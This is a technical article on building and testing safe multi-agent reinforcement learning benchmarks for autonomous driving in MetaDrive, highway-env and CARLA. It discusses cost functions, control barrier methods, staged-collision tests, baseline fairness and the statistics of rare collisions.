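Li and colleagues suggested combining MetaDrive's safety and multi-agent tasks. MetaDrive has separate components for placing obstacles, running background traffic and handling learned cars, and a developer can add the obstacle component to a multi-agent task with one command. This makes the road more dangerous, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the safety cost or set a limit on it.

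Replacing the cost function is fairly easy. This version for the tollgate includes the booths and records what happened:

```
from metadrive import MultiAgentTollgateEnv

class TollgateWithCost(MultiAgentTollgateEnv):
    def cost_function(self, vehicle_id):
        car = self.agents[vehicle_id]
        events = {
            "off_road": self._is_out_of_road(car),
            "vehicle": car.crash_vehicle,
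            "object": car.crash_object,
            "building": car.crash_building,
        }
        cost = float(any(events.values()))
        return cost, {"cost": cost, "cost_events": events}
```

Keeping the events separate lets researchers set different limits for collisions and for leaving the road. It also captures collisions that happen off the road, which the standard function would miss.

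By default, MetaDrive gives a reward of −5 for hitting a vehicle, so a crash counts in both the reward and the cost. Setting `crash_vehicle_penalty` to 0 removes the −5, but the code then replaces the driving reward for that step with 0, so a car that would have earned 1 for moving forward a metre gets nothing. This loss is trivial if the crash ends the trip, but it adds up if the developer lets cars drive on after contact. To avoid it, the developer has to replace the reward function as well.

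MetaDrive's standard cost also does not count near misses, so a developer simulating 30 or 40 cars may want to add a graded cost, which would need its own limit.

### IP3O with ten cars

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried a constrained algorithm on two of the multi-agent tasks, the junction and the parking lot. Their method, IP3O, adds a penalty to PPO's training objective, but starts to act before the policy reaches its cost limit. If $x$ is roughly the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is a fixed multiple of

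$$\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, the penalty rises in proportion to the excess. Below it, the penalty is negative, which gives the policy a bonus that can't exceed $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a policy 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of about 0.32, and one 5 below gets almost 0.5. Going far below the limit adds little to the bonus, which is meant to keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

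For MetaDrive, Hazra and colleagues report the total reward of all ten cars but no cost, crash rate or cost limit. In their single-agent tests with simulated robots, they plotted both reward and cost against a stated limit. The total reward on MetaDrive was comparable to that of MAPPO and of a multi-agent version of P3O, another penalty method. They say their safety objective used an "agent termination factor", but give no formula for it. The experiment shows that the method can train ten cars without losing much reward, but not that it makes them safer.

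The total reward partly reflects crashes, because each evaluation episode ends as soon as any car crashes, whereas training episodes continued until more than half of the cars were gone. But the total can't separate safety from speed. If ten cars each earn 1 per step and one crashes at step 60, the total is 600, ignoring the crash penalty. Ten slower cars that each earn 0.6 per step and finish safely at step 100 also earn 600. Publishing the number of collisions and road departures in the same evaluation episodes would have mostly resolved this ambiguity.

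### Hierarchical learning with control barriers

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) measured safety more directly, but without a cost limit. They object that such limits apply to an average over whole episodes, whereas a car should stay safe at every moment.

Each car has two levels of control. The upper level chooses one of five manoeuvres: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lane to the left or right. The lower level turns that choice into steering and acceleration, subject to a control barrier function. This is a function $b$ that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it isn't. For two cars, $b$ could be the distance between them minus a safe distance that grows with speed. The lower level allows only controls that satisfy

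$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge -k\,b,$$

where $k$ sets how fast the car may use up its safety margin. If $k$ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1. At zero it may not shrink at all, so in theory it never becomes negative. Similar conditions keep the car away from the road edge and the toll booths. At every step, a small optimisation problem finds the best controls that meet all the conditions, and training tunes the settings of this problem, including $k$.

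This gives a mathematical guarantee if the car starts safe and the conditions continue to hold. The guarantee requires an accurate prediction of how each control will move the car. Ahmad and colleagues' controller predicted this motion with a simplified bicycle model, while MetaDrive simulated it with a more detailed physics engine. Ahmad and colleagues also assumed that suitable controls would be available, but a car boxed in at speed may not have any.

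The method was tested on four of MetaDrive's tasks and a new motorway merge with 15 cars. The merge replaced the parking lot task, on the grounds that its low speeds make safety less challenging. That may be true of severe crashes, but the new set omits the task on which earlier methods did by far the worst in the 2021 results.

A car succeeded if it reached its destination and failed if it crashed or left the road. After finishing, it stayed in place for ten steps, and hitting it also counted as a failure. Across the five tasks and four versions of the method, between 93% and 99% of cars succeeded. With the best earlier method, 48% succeeded in the merge and 11% at the tollgate. Traffic density made little difference at the junction, where between 94% and 97% of cars succeeded with 20, 30 or 40 cars.

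The barrier function seems to account for much of this. In one test, each car chose its manoeuvres at random. In another, the researchers replaced the lower level with a controller that had no barrier function.

| Task | Full method | Random manoeuvres | No barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Junction | 97% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 0% |
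| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 0% |

In the merge, random manoeuvres with the barrier did almost twice as well as the best earlier method. Learned coordination mattered more in the roundabout and the bottleneck. The last column somewhat exaggerates the barrier's effect, because those tests also changed the controller. The barrier's settings mattered too. When the researchers used arbitrary fixed settings instead of learned ones, success fell to 52% in the merge and zero in the other tasks.

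None of the methods they compared on MetaDrive had a cost constraint. They tested MAPPO-Lagrangian, which does have one, only on simpler tasks outside MetaDrive. It is therefore unclear how much of the performance gap on MetaDrive comes from the barriers and how much from handling safety separately from the reward. They tried to strengthen the earlier methods by raising the safety penalties in the reward, but the results were erratic. In the bottleneck, independent PPO succeeded 9% of the time with the original penalty, 58% with five times the penalty and 18% with ten times.

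The earlier methods' scores also differ greatly from those in the 2021 paper, even on tasks with the same name.

| Task | Cars, 2021 and 2025 | Independent PPO, 2021 and 2025 | CoPO, 2021 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 30, 30 | 74%, 72% | 78%, 73% |
| Roundabout | 40, 30 | 65%, 85% | 74%, 80% |
| Bottleneck | 20, 25 | 74%, 9% | 73%, 75% |
| Tollgate | 40, 40 | 75%, 8% | 80%, 0% |

Having fewer cars could explain the better scores in the roundabout, but not CoPO's fall from 80% to zero at the tollgate, where the number of cars was the same. Possible causes include training settings, the treatment of stopped cars and the version of MetaDrive. Li and colleagues used version 0.2.5 and warned that their results differed from an earlier paper's because the simulator had changed. A new study therefore has to rerun its baselines in its own version of the environment, and a score close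 to zero for a familiar method is a reason for caution.

### Connected cars in CARLA

CARLA is a heavier simulator of city driving, with realistic graphics, weather and sensors. Developers have built multi-agent software on it, such as MACAD. Zhang, Han and colleagues used CARLA for one of the earlier constrained multi-agent designs, in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios*, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2023.

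In one scenario, three learned cars approach a junction while a background vehicle runs a red light. In another, they drive along a motorway where a background vehicle suddenly brakes hard. A denser motorway test has five learned cars and five background vehicles. The learned cars share sensor data within 100 metres and also receive information from roadside equipment. Each chooses among seven actions: keeping its lane and speed, changing lane to the left or right, braking, or applying one of three levels of throttle. The reward is a weighted sum of the cars' speeds.

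The "cost" is the distance to the nearest vehicle before or after the step, whichever is smaller. A higher cost is therefore safer, the opposite of most benchmarks. The constraint requires each car's expected discounted total cost to be at least 10, with a discount factor of 0.9.

If the distances are in metres and the code doesn't rescale them, this is a very weak constraint. A car that always stays one metre from its nearest neighbour has a long-run total of

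$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10,$$

which meets the requirement. But the distance is between the cars' positions, and two ordinary cars whose positions are a metre apart have almost certainly collided. A car that starts ten metres from its neighbour meets the requirement in the first step, whatever happens next. Adding up distances also lets a large gap at one moment make up for a tiny one at another. A cost based on the shortfall below a safe distance would fix both problems, and it would work with MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian without reversing the sign.

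Most of the protection comes from a separate safety shield. Before a car acts, the shield checks whether each possible action has steering and acceleration that satisfy a control barrier function, and removes the actions that don't. If none remain, the car makes an emergency stop. The safe distance includes the distance travelled during the reaction time, the difference between the two cars' braking distances, and a fixed buffer. If a car at 20 metres per second follows one at 10, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, their braking distances are 25 and 6.25 metres, a difference of 18.75 metres. A one-second reaction time adds 20 metres, giving 38.75 metres before the buffer. The shield also uses the actions that neighbouring cars communicate, so that two cars don't move into the same gap.

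| Test | No shield | Shield, simpler network | Full method | Full method, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 20% | 86% | 94% | 44% |
| Motorway | 2% | 90% | 90% | Not reported |
| Dense motorway | 0% | 70% | 78% | 48% |

The figures are the percentages of runs without a collision. The version with no shield still had the constraint, yet it crashed in at least 80% of runs. That fits the calculation above, although 200 training episodes per scenario may also have been too few. The shield's effect is large enough to be convincing, but the benefit of the more complex network is less certain. Every test percentage is even, which would fit 50 runs per test. If so, the difference between 86% and 94% at the junction is only four runs.

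### What the extra detail buys

With realistic sensors, a car has to notice a danger before it can react. At Zhang and colleagues' junction, a car without communication can't detect the vehicle running the red light until it comes into view, and the collision-free rate drops from 94% to 44%. A simulator that gives every policy the exact positions of all nearby vehicles would not reproduce this effect, but a lighter simulator can reproduce part of it by hiding vehicles that are out of sight. MetaDrive's simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction, already does something similar. CARLA's images matter more when the policy, or the system that supplies its input, has to recognise vehicles from camera data and can make mistakes.

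Simulators with more detailed physics test braking and steering better. A control barrier may work perfectly when the simulator uses the same simple equations as the controller, then fail when a car takes longer to slow down than those equations predict. MetaDrive and CARLA both simulate vehicle dynamics in more detail than highway-env, which moves its cars with a simple model, so MetaDrive may be enough for these tests.

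The hardware reported in published studies gives a rough idea of the computing power needed. Zhang and colleagues ran scenarios with three learned cars in CARLA on a server with a 32-core processor and four professional graphics cards. Hazra and colleagues trained ten cars in MetaDrive on a computer with one consumer graphics card and 16 GB of memory. Ahmad and colleagues used one professional card and 32 processor cores for up to 45 cars, and found that collecting the driving data took most of the computation. These studies used different networks and amounts of training, so comparing them doesn't show how much slower CARLA itself is.

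Simulator speed matters for measuring safety because good policies rarely crash, so estimating their crash rate takes many test runs. At a crash rate of 1%, 50 runs will contain no crash about 60% of the time. A developer could train the policies and run most of the tests in MetaDrive, which is faster, then use CARLA for a smaller set of scenarios where sensors or vehicle dynamics are likely to affect the results. The policies would need matching observations and actions in both simulators, and the cost function would have to penalize the same events.

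## Testing whether the benchmark measures safety

Training can run normally on a faulty benchmark. Two policies may train for days with smooth reward curves while the cost function assigns the cost of every crash to the wrong car. Several tests can find such faults without any training, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Replaying a single-car drive

Adding support for more controlled vehicles shouldn't change what happens when there is only one. To check this, the developer sets the adapted environment to one controlled vehicle and sends the same fixed list of actions to it and to the original simulator, with the same random seed. For the highway-env junction with the `PerCarStep` wrapper, the comparison could look like this:

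```
def compare(original, adapted, actions, seed):
    a, _ = original.reset(seed=seed)
    b, _ = adapted.reset(seed=seed)
    assert np.array_equal(a, b[0])
    for action in actions:
        a, reward, ended, timed_out, _ = original.step(action)
        b, rewards, _, _, info = adapted.step((action,))
        assert np.array_equal(a, b[0])
        assert np.isclose(reward, rewards[0])
        assert (ended or timed_out) == info["episode_over"]
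        if ended or timed_out:
            break
```

To check each ending, the test needs at least one drive that crashes, one that arrives and one that runs out of time. If the adaptation deliberately removes the crash penalty, the developer should restore it for this test. Comparing the positions of every vehicle on the road is stricter than comparing observations, which leave out distant vehicles.

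EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment at high speed, has rewritten highway-env in C++ and needs the same kind of test. According to EnvPool's *Highway*, observations in the two motorway tasks must match the original bit for bit when there is no traffic, and rewards, both end-of-episode flags, speed and crash status must match too. For all 18 tasks, including the multi-agent junction, two copies of the C++ version with the same seed must match each other. This shows that the C++ version is repeatable but not that it is correct, because the two copies would still match if cars always passed through each other at the junction. Anyone using the C++ junction for safety research should therefore compare its traffic and collisions with the original.

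It may be impossible to reproduce a run exactly on different hardware. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for multi-agent games that mix cooperation and competition, replays a constant policy with a fixed seed and reproduces the released trajectory to within a relative error of $1.7\times10^{-7}$. In traffic, a tiny difference can determine whether a background vehicle brakes and make the two runs diverge, so checking that runs match within a tolerance works best over short drives.

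Repeated runs of the original simulator are also worth comparing. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that MetaDrive can generate different traffic at each reset even when the scenario seed stays the same. A reused simulator also carried over some state between episodes. Once they fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for each episode, five repeated episodes gave identical rewards, costs and lengths.

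### Staged collisions and near misses

The replay does not test the second car or the new cost function. To test those, the developer stages events whose correct cost is known in advance. Suppose a benchmark assigns each controlled car a cost of 5 when it first makes contact with something. It also assigns the time-to-collision cost to both cars in a pair, with thresholds of 4 seconds and 20 metres. The first five rows of the table leave out the near-miss cost.

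| Staged event | First car's cost | Second car's cost | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first car hits the second | 5 | 5 | The code checks only one car |
| The second car hits a background vehicle | 0 | 5 | The code reads the first car's crash flag |
| Two background vehicles collide | 0 | 0 | Policies pay for traffic they don't control |
| The two cars stay in contact for six steps | 5 | 5 | One crash counts several times |
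| The first car arrives, then the second crashes | 0 | 5 | One car's ending cuts off the other's cost |
| The cars are 12 m apart and closing at 6 m/s | 2 | 2 | The gap, speed or cost attribution is wrong |
| The cars are 12 m apart at equal speeds | 0 | 0 | The code uses a car's own speed instead of the closing speed |

In highway-env, a test can set each vehicle's position, heading and speed directly after a reset. Positions are measured at the vehicles' centres, so a 12-metre gap between two 5-metre cars in the same lane means placing them 17 metres apart. The tests should also include a near miss that begins and ends between two decisions, and should repeat every event with the cars' roles swapped.

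Even a correctly computed cost can fail to reach the learning algorithm. One way to check is to replace the cost with a constant well above the limit for a few rounds of training. If the algorithm receives it, the Lagrange multiplier will rise in each round.

Logging the multiplier also lets researchers check why a method works. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text description, to a constrained driving algorithm. The scores gave the policy a bonus for safe-looking scenes and also entered the multiplier update, where they were supposed to give early warning of collisions. In June 2026, they wrote in *Seeing Before Colliding* that the warning made the multiplier rise faster. In September they replayed the logged updates without the warning, and the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run, so the warning had almost no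 effect, though the bonus may have had one.

### Reference policies

The next step is to run a few policies whose results are roughly predictable.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Arrivals | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Low | High | Few | A low cost suggests a loose limit or missing events |
| Always braking | Low | Near zero | None | A high reward means the task pays cars for standing still |
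| Rule-based driver | Moderate | Low | Most | A high cost suggests the limit may be impossible to meet |
| Unconstrained learning | High | Above the limit | Many | A cost below the limit means the constraint has nothing to do |
| Constrained learning | Slightly lower | Within the limit | Nearly as many | Few arrivals suggest that the policy avoids danger by not driving |

The simulator's background driver can serve as the rule-based driver for the controlled cars. Running it tests whether ordinary careful driving can meet the limit. If such driving can't, a constrained algorithm may fail because the task is impossible.

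Training agents without the safety constraint shows whether the cost limit is too loose. In *CRAX*, plain PPO met the limit on two of the eight easiest tasks, so those two are useful only for comparing rewards.

The problem in the last row of the table occurs in practice. Tetteh and Fleming also tested policies on a race track with barriers, where the policies completed none of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Lower cost on this track mostly reflected less driving. Across six groups of policies, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98, although two groups accounted for much of this.

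In their June paper, Tetteh and Fleming reported an average reward of 31.8 on the track for the full method and described its return as substantive. That figure included the CLIP bonus, which hid how little reward came from the environment itself. When they tested the same runs without the bonus, the reward was 0.06. Tests should therefore use the environment's own reward, with any training bonus removed.

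In traffic, a policy may drive normally in some episodes and hardly move in others. On the hardest of Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive settings, the CLIP method reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit, from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary constrained method. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from cars that hardly moved.

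A benchmark with several cars should count arrivals for each one. *IntNet* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, reports the share of episodes in which every learned car arrives and the share in which at least one crashes. If these shares were 70% and 5%, at least 25% of episodes would have ended without a crash but with a car stuck, lost or out of time. These figures don't show whether the same car waits every time while the others go.

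Du and colleagues give a more extreme case, using simple moving agents instead of cars. With nine agents, their method had an average cost of 7. This seems to be the total for the team, in which case the average cost per agent was within the limit of 1. But all nine agents reached their goals in only 3% of tests. No other method got all nine to their goals in any test, so the result is an improvement, but reporting only that the method met its limit would be misleading.

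### Fair baselines

A comparison between two algorithms should give both the same observations. Du and colleagues gave their versions of MACPO and MAPPO information about the whole scene, while their own method used nearby observations and messages from neighbours. Their method did better, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm rather than the format of its input. Zheng and Gu's benchmark raises the same problem because the follower sees the leader's action before acting.

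The baselines also need access to the same costs. If an algorithm never receives a safety signal, as with the unconstrained baselines in LaMaSafe-Highway, beating it shows only that some signal is better than none. A fairer baseline subtracts the cost from the reward. *CRAX* includes one, and the table shows the percentage of tasks on which it and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier each kept average cost below the limit.

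| Difficulty | Cost subtracted from the reward | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Level 2 | 38% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 25% | 100% |

The multiplier had no safety advantage on the easiest tasks. On harder ones it was much more reliable, although it often earned less reward than other constrained methods. A benchmark with only easy traffic could fail to show both the greater reliability and the lower reward.

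Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. In *CRAX*, three constrained methods initially earned rewards between 25 and 34 on a block-pushing task, less than another method. Reducing a general PPO setting that limits how far the policy changes in each update, and is unrelated to safety, raised their rewards to about 81 and put them ahead. Tetteh and Fleming saw a similar reversal on the race track. The cost exceeded 100 in 8.0% of their method's episodes, compared with 18.3% for a baseline with different training settings and 2.5% for one with matching settings. They drew no conclusion about safety from either comparison because the matched baseline had only two training runs.

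All constrained methods should also use the same cost limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) makes this easy to check by publishing a command that runs every baseline at a limit of 0 with five seeds.

The most important baseline for a driving benchmark is probably unconstrained learning with a well-tuned collision penalty, since that is what many developers would otherwise use. The researcher can reasonably try penalties of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and choose one on scenarios kept separate from the final test. The rule for choosing should be fixed in advance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a rule to pick a fixed weight on the cost. The rule picks the weight with the fewest violations among those whose reward is not clearly below the reward with no weight. Once the penalty is chosen, the researcher retrains that version with new seeds and tests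 it.

The range of penalties tested should include some that are too large to work. Du and colleagues set their collision penalty to half the reward for reaching a goal, after finding that larger penalties made agents no safer and kept the reward from converging.

Another baseline penalises only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Very large weights make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match the constrained problem at a finite weight, under extra conditions.

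A constrained method should earn more reward or complete more trips than the tuned penalty at the same collision rate. Suppose a penalty of 30 gives 2 collisions and 90 arrivals per 100 episodes, and a constrained method with a limit of 2 collisions gives 2 collisions and 91 arrivals. The two drive about equally well. The constrained method may still be more useful if it needed one training run and tuning the penalty took seven.

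Changing the limit is an easy way to test that advantage. *CRAX* trained PPO with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost followed the limit in every task. A penalty would need a new search for each limit, and the search might fail. In one experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, no penalty across six orders of magnitude hit the intended constraint level. The closest one that satisfied the constraint gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the multiplier method. The count of training runs should include any used to tune the multiplier's settings.

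### How rare collisions affect the evidence

Suppose a policy has no collisions in 100 independent test episodes. If its true collision rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 2.95\%.$$

A policy that completes $n$ episodes without a collision could still have a collision rate as high as roughly $3/n$. After 100 such episodes, for example, it could still crash in up to about 3 episodes out of 100.

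| Episodes without a collision | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

*IntNet* uses 100 test episodes, which is enough to find large differences in collision rate but not to establish that collisions are rare. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% takes even more episodes, about 2,300 per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

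These calculations assume that the episodes are independent. If the policy always picks the same action in the same situation and the simulator resets to the same traffic, 100 episodes are one episode repeated 100 times. Five cars in 100 episodes don't provide 500 independent trials either, because the cars affect each other. If a policy enters the junction in only 20 of 100 episodes, it has completed at most 20 crossings, so the first row of the table is a better guide to how safely it crosses.

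More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Test episodes measure how one trained policy behaves, while separate training seeds show how much results vary between runs. Suppose three runs have collision rates of 0%, 0% and 12%, each measured over 1,000 episodes. The pooled rate is 4%, with a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points if we treat all 3,000 episodes as independent. But none of the three policies crashes 4% of the time, and the next run might produce a policy that rarely crashes or one that crashes often.

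*CRAX* trained every method with 20 seeds to measure how quickly the uncertainty in the average score shrinks as seeds are added. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. This fell to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so later runs can contradict a result that looks precise with three seeds.

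Repeating a seed doesn't necessarily repeat the result. Tetteh and Fleming trained two groups with the same settings on the hardest MetaDrive roads. Across the four seeds that both groups used, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 differed by 11.5 percentage points. This is nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement they attributed to their method.

They estimated the uncertainty in that improvement with a bootstrap. From each method's ten training runs, they drew ten at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the methods. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences ranged from a reduction of 3.2 points to one of 21.8. This is fairly convincing evidence of an improvement, but its size remains uncertain. Resampling individual episodes would have given the wrong uncertainty, because episodes driven by the same policy are all affected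 by how its training went.

Using few seeds also limits significance tests. With three runs of each of two methods, there are only 20 ways to split the six runs into three for the first method and three for the second. A one-sided permutation test therefore can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of the first method beats every run of the second.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier work on Atari games, in which comparing averages from five runs produced false improvements more than half the time. That work recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This average is useful for rewards but risky for collisions, since it can discard the one run in which the agents learned to drive dangerously.

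*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids that problem. It trains each method with ten seeds, chooses which version of each policy to keep based on ten-episode evaluations, and then tests that version on 1,000 further episodes. For safety, it reports the share of safe episodes across all runs, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst run. The separate test episodes also matter because a policy chosen for having no collisions in ten episodes may have avoided them by chance.

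### New traffic, partners and roads

A policy can pass all these tests by learning how the vehicles it trained with usually behave. Further tests should change one condition at a time, so that a failure can be traced to that condition. *Coordination Matters* (2026) does this for cooperative agents outside driving, with nine settings that separately vary the number of agents, the number of tasks and the size of the space.

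The developer can vary the density and driving style of background traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) varies surrounding drivers' preferred gap, how often they speed, how they change lanes and how likely they are to behave aggressively. It reports collision-free episodes separately for training and for use after training, which shows whether a policy that ended up safe crashed often while it was learning.

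A separate test is needed to see how policies handle partners they did not train with. Suppose five training runs each produce a policy for the first car and one for the second. Pairing policies from the same run gives 5 combinations, and mixing runs gives another 20. If collisions rise from 1% in the same-run pairs to 15% in the mixed ones, the cars have probably learned conventions about who goes first that only work with the partner they trained with. Adding a rule-based partner shows whether they can also cope with a driver whose behavior was not learned.

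Adding vehicles usually makes traffic denser unless the road grows with them. Du and colleagues trained with three agents and tested with up to 96 in a larger area. More than 90% of tests succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent. This is an impressive navigation result, but it doesn't show that agents kept to the limit of one collision each. Episodes in these tests also lasted 200 steps, twice as long as in the earlier experiments, which gave agents more time to collide. A benchmark should report cost per vehicle and check it against the original limit.

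Testing on unseen roads requires checking that they were not in the training set. *Seeing Before Colliding* reported that the CLIP method cut the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 41% to 26% on medium-difficulty MetaDrive roads. These roads were meant to be new, but all of them came from the training set. The test used scenario seeds starting at 10,000, and the evaluation code divided each seed by the number of training scenarios and used the remainder. With either 100 or 10,000 training scenarios, seed 10,000 becomes scenario 0.

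The June paper noticed this kind of overlap and tried to avoid it by using 10,000 scenarios. In September, with fixed traffic, more episodes and some newly trained policies, the medium-difficulty improvement disappeared, with rates of 26% without the CLIP scores and 28% with them. These roads were still in the training set and several things changed at once, so the overlap alone may not explain the difference. Printing the scenario number after each reset would have revealed the overlap.

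Even unseen generated roads may be too similar to the training roads. Li and colleagues found that training on more of MetaDrive's generated maps improved results on new generated maps but not on maps from real traffic recordings. Adding recorded scenarios to the training set did help. A good result on new generated roads is therefore evidence of performance on that generator's roads, and a claim about real road layouts needs a separate test.

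### What to publish

A published benchmark should include enough information for someone else to repeat both the training and the safety calculation:

- the simulator version, the environment name and all changed settings
- the cost code, the staged-event tests, and the cost limits with their discount factors
- the rules for crashes, arrivals, time limits and replacement vehicles
- the training seeds, the test seeds and the scenario numbers they produce
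- the observations, rewards and costs that each algorithm received, and the number of tuning runs
- the saved policies and the results of every run, including failures

Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios their policies encountered in training, so they couldn't measure how much the test scenarios overlapped with the training ones. A list of seeds would not have been enough to measure that overlap.

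*Coopetition-Gym v1* offers three levels of reproduction. The first takes ten minutes and needs no graphics card. The second retrains one algorithm and checks whether its learning curve stays within one standard error of the published one. The third takes several days on a cluster. For a driving benchmark, the replay and the staged collisions would make a good ten-minute check.

The results should include one row for each vehicle in each episode. For a two-car junction, a few rows might look like this.

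| Training seed | Episode | Vehicle | Reward | Cost | Collisions | Arrived | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | First | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Arrival |
| 3 | 41 | Second | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | No | Time limit |
| 3 | 42 | First | 4.5 | 5 | 1 | No | Crash with the second car |
| 3 | 42 | Second | 3.0 | 5 | 1 | No | Crash with the first car |

A table of averages would not show that the second car never arrived. With the individual rows, other researchers can also apply a different cost limit or calculate the uncertainty across seeds without rerunning the simulator.
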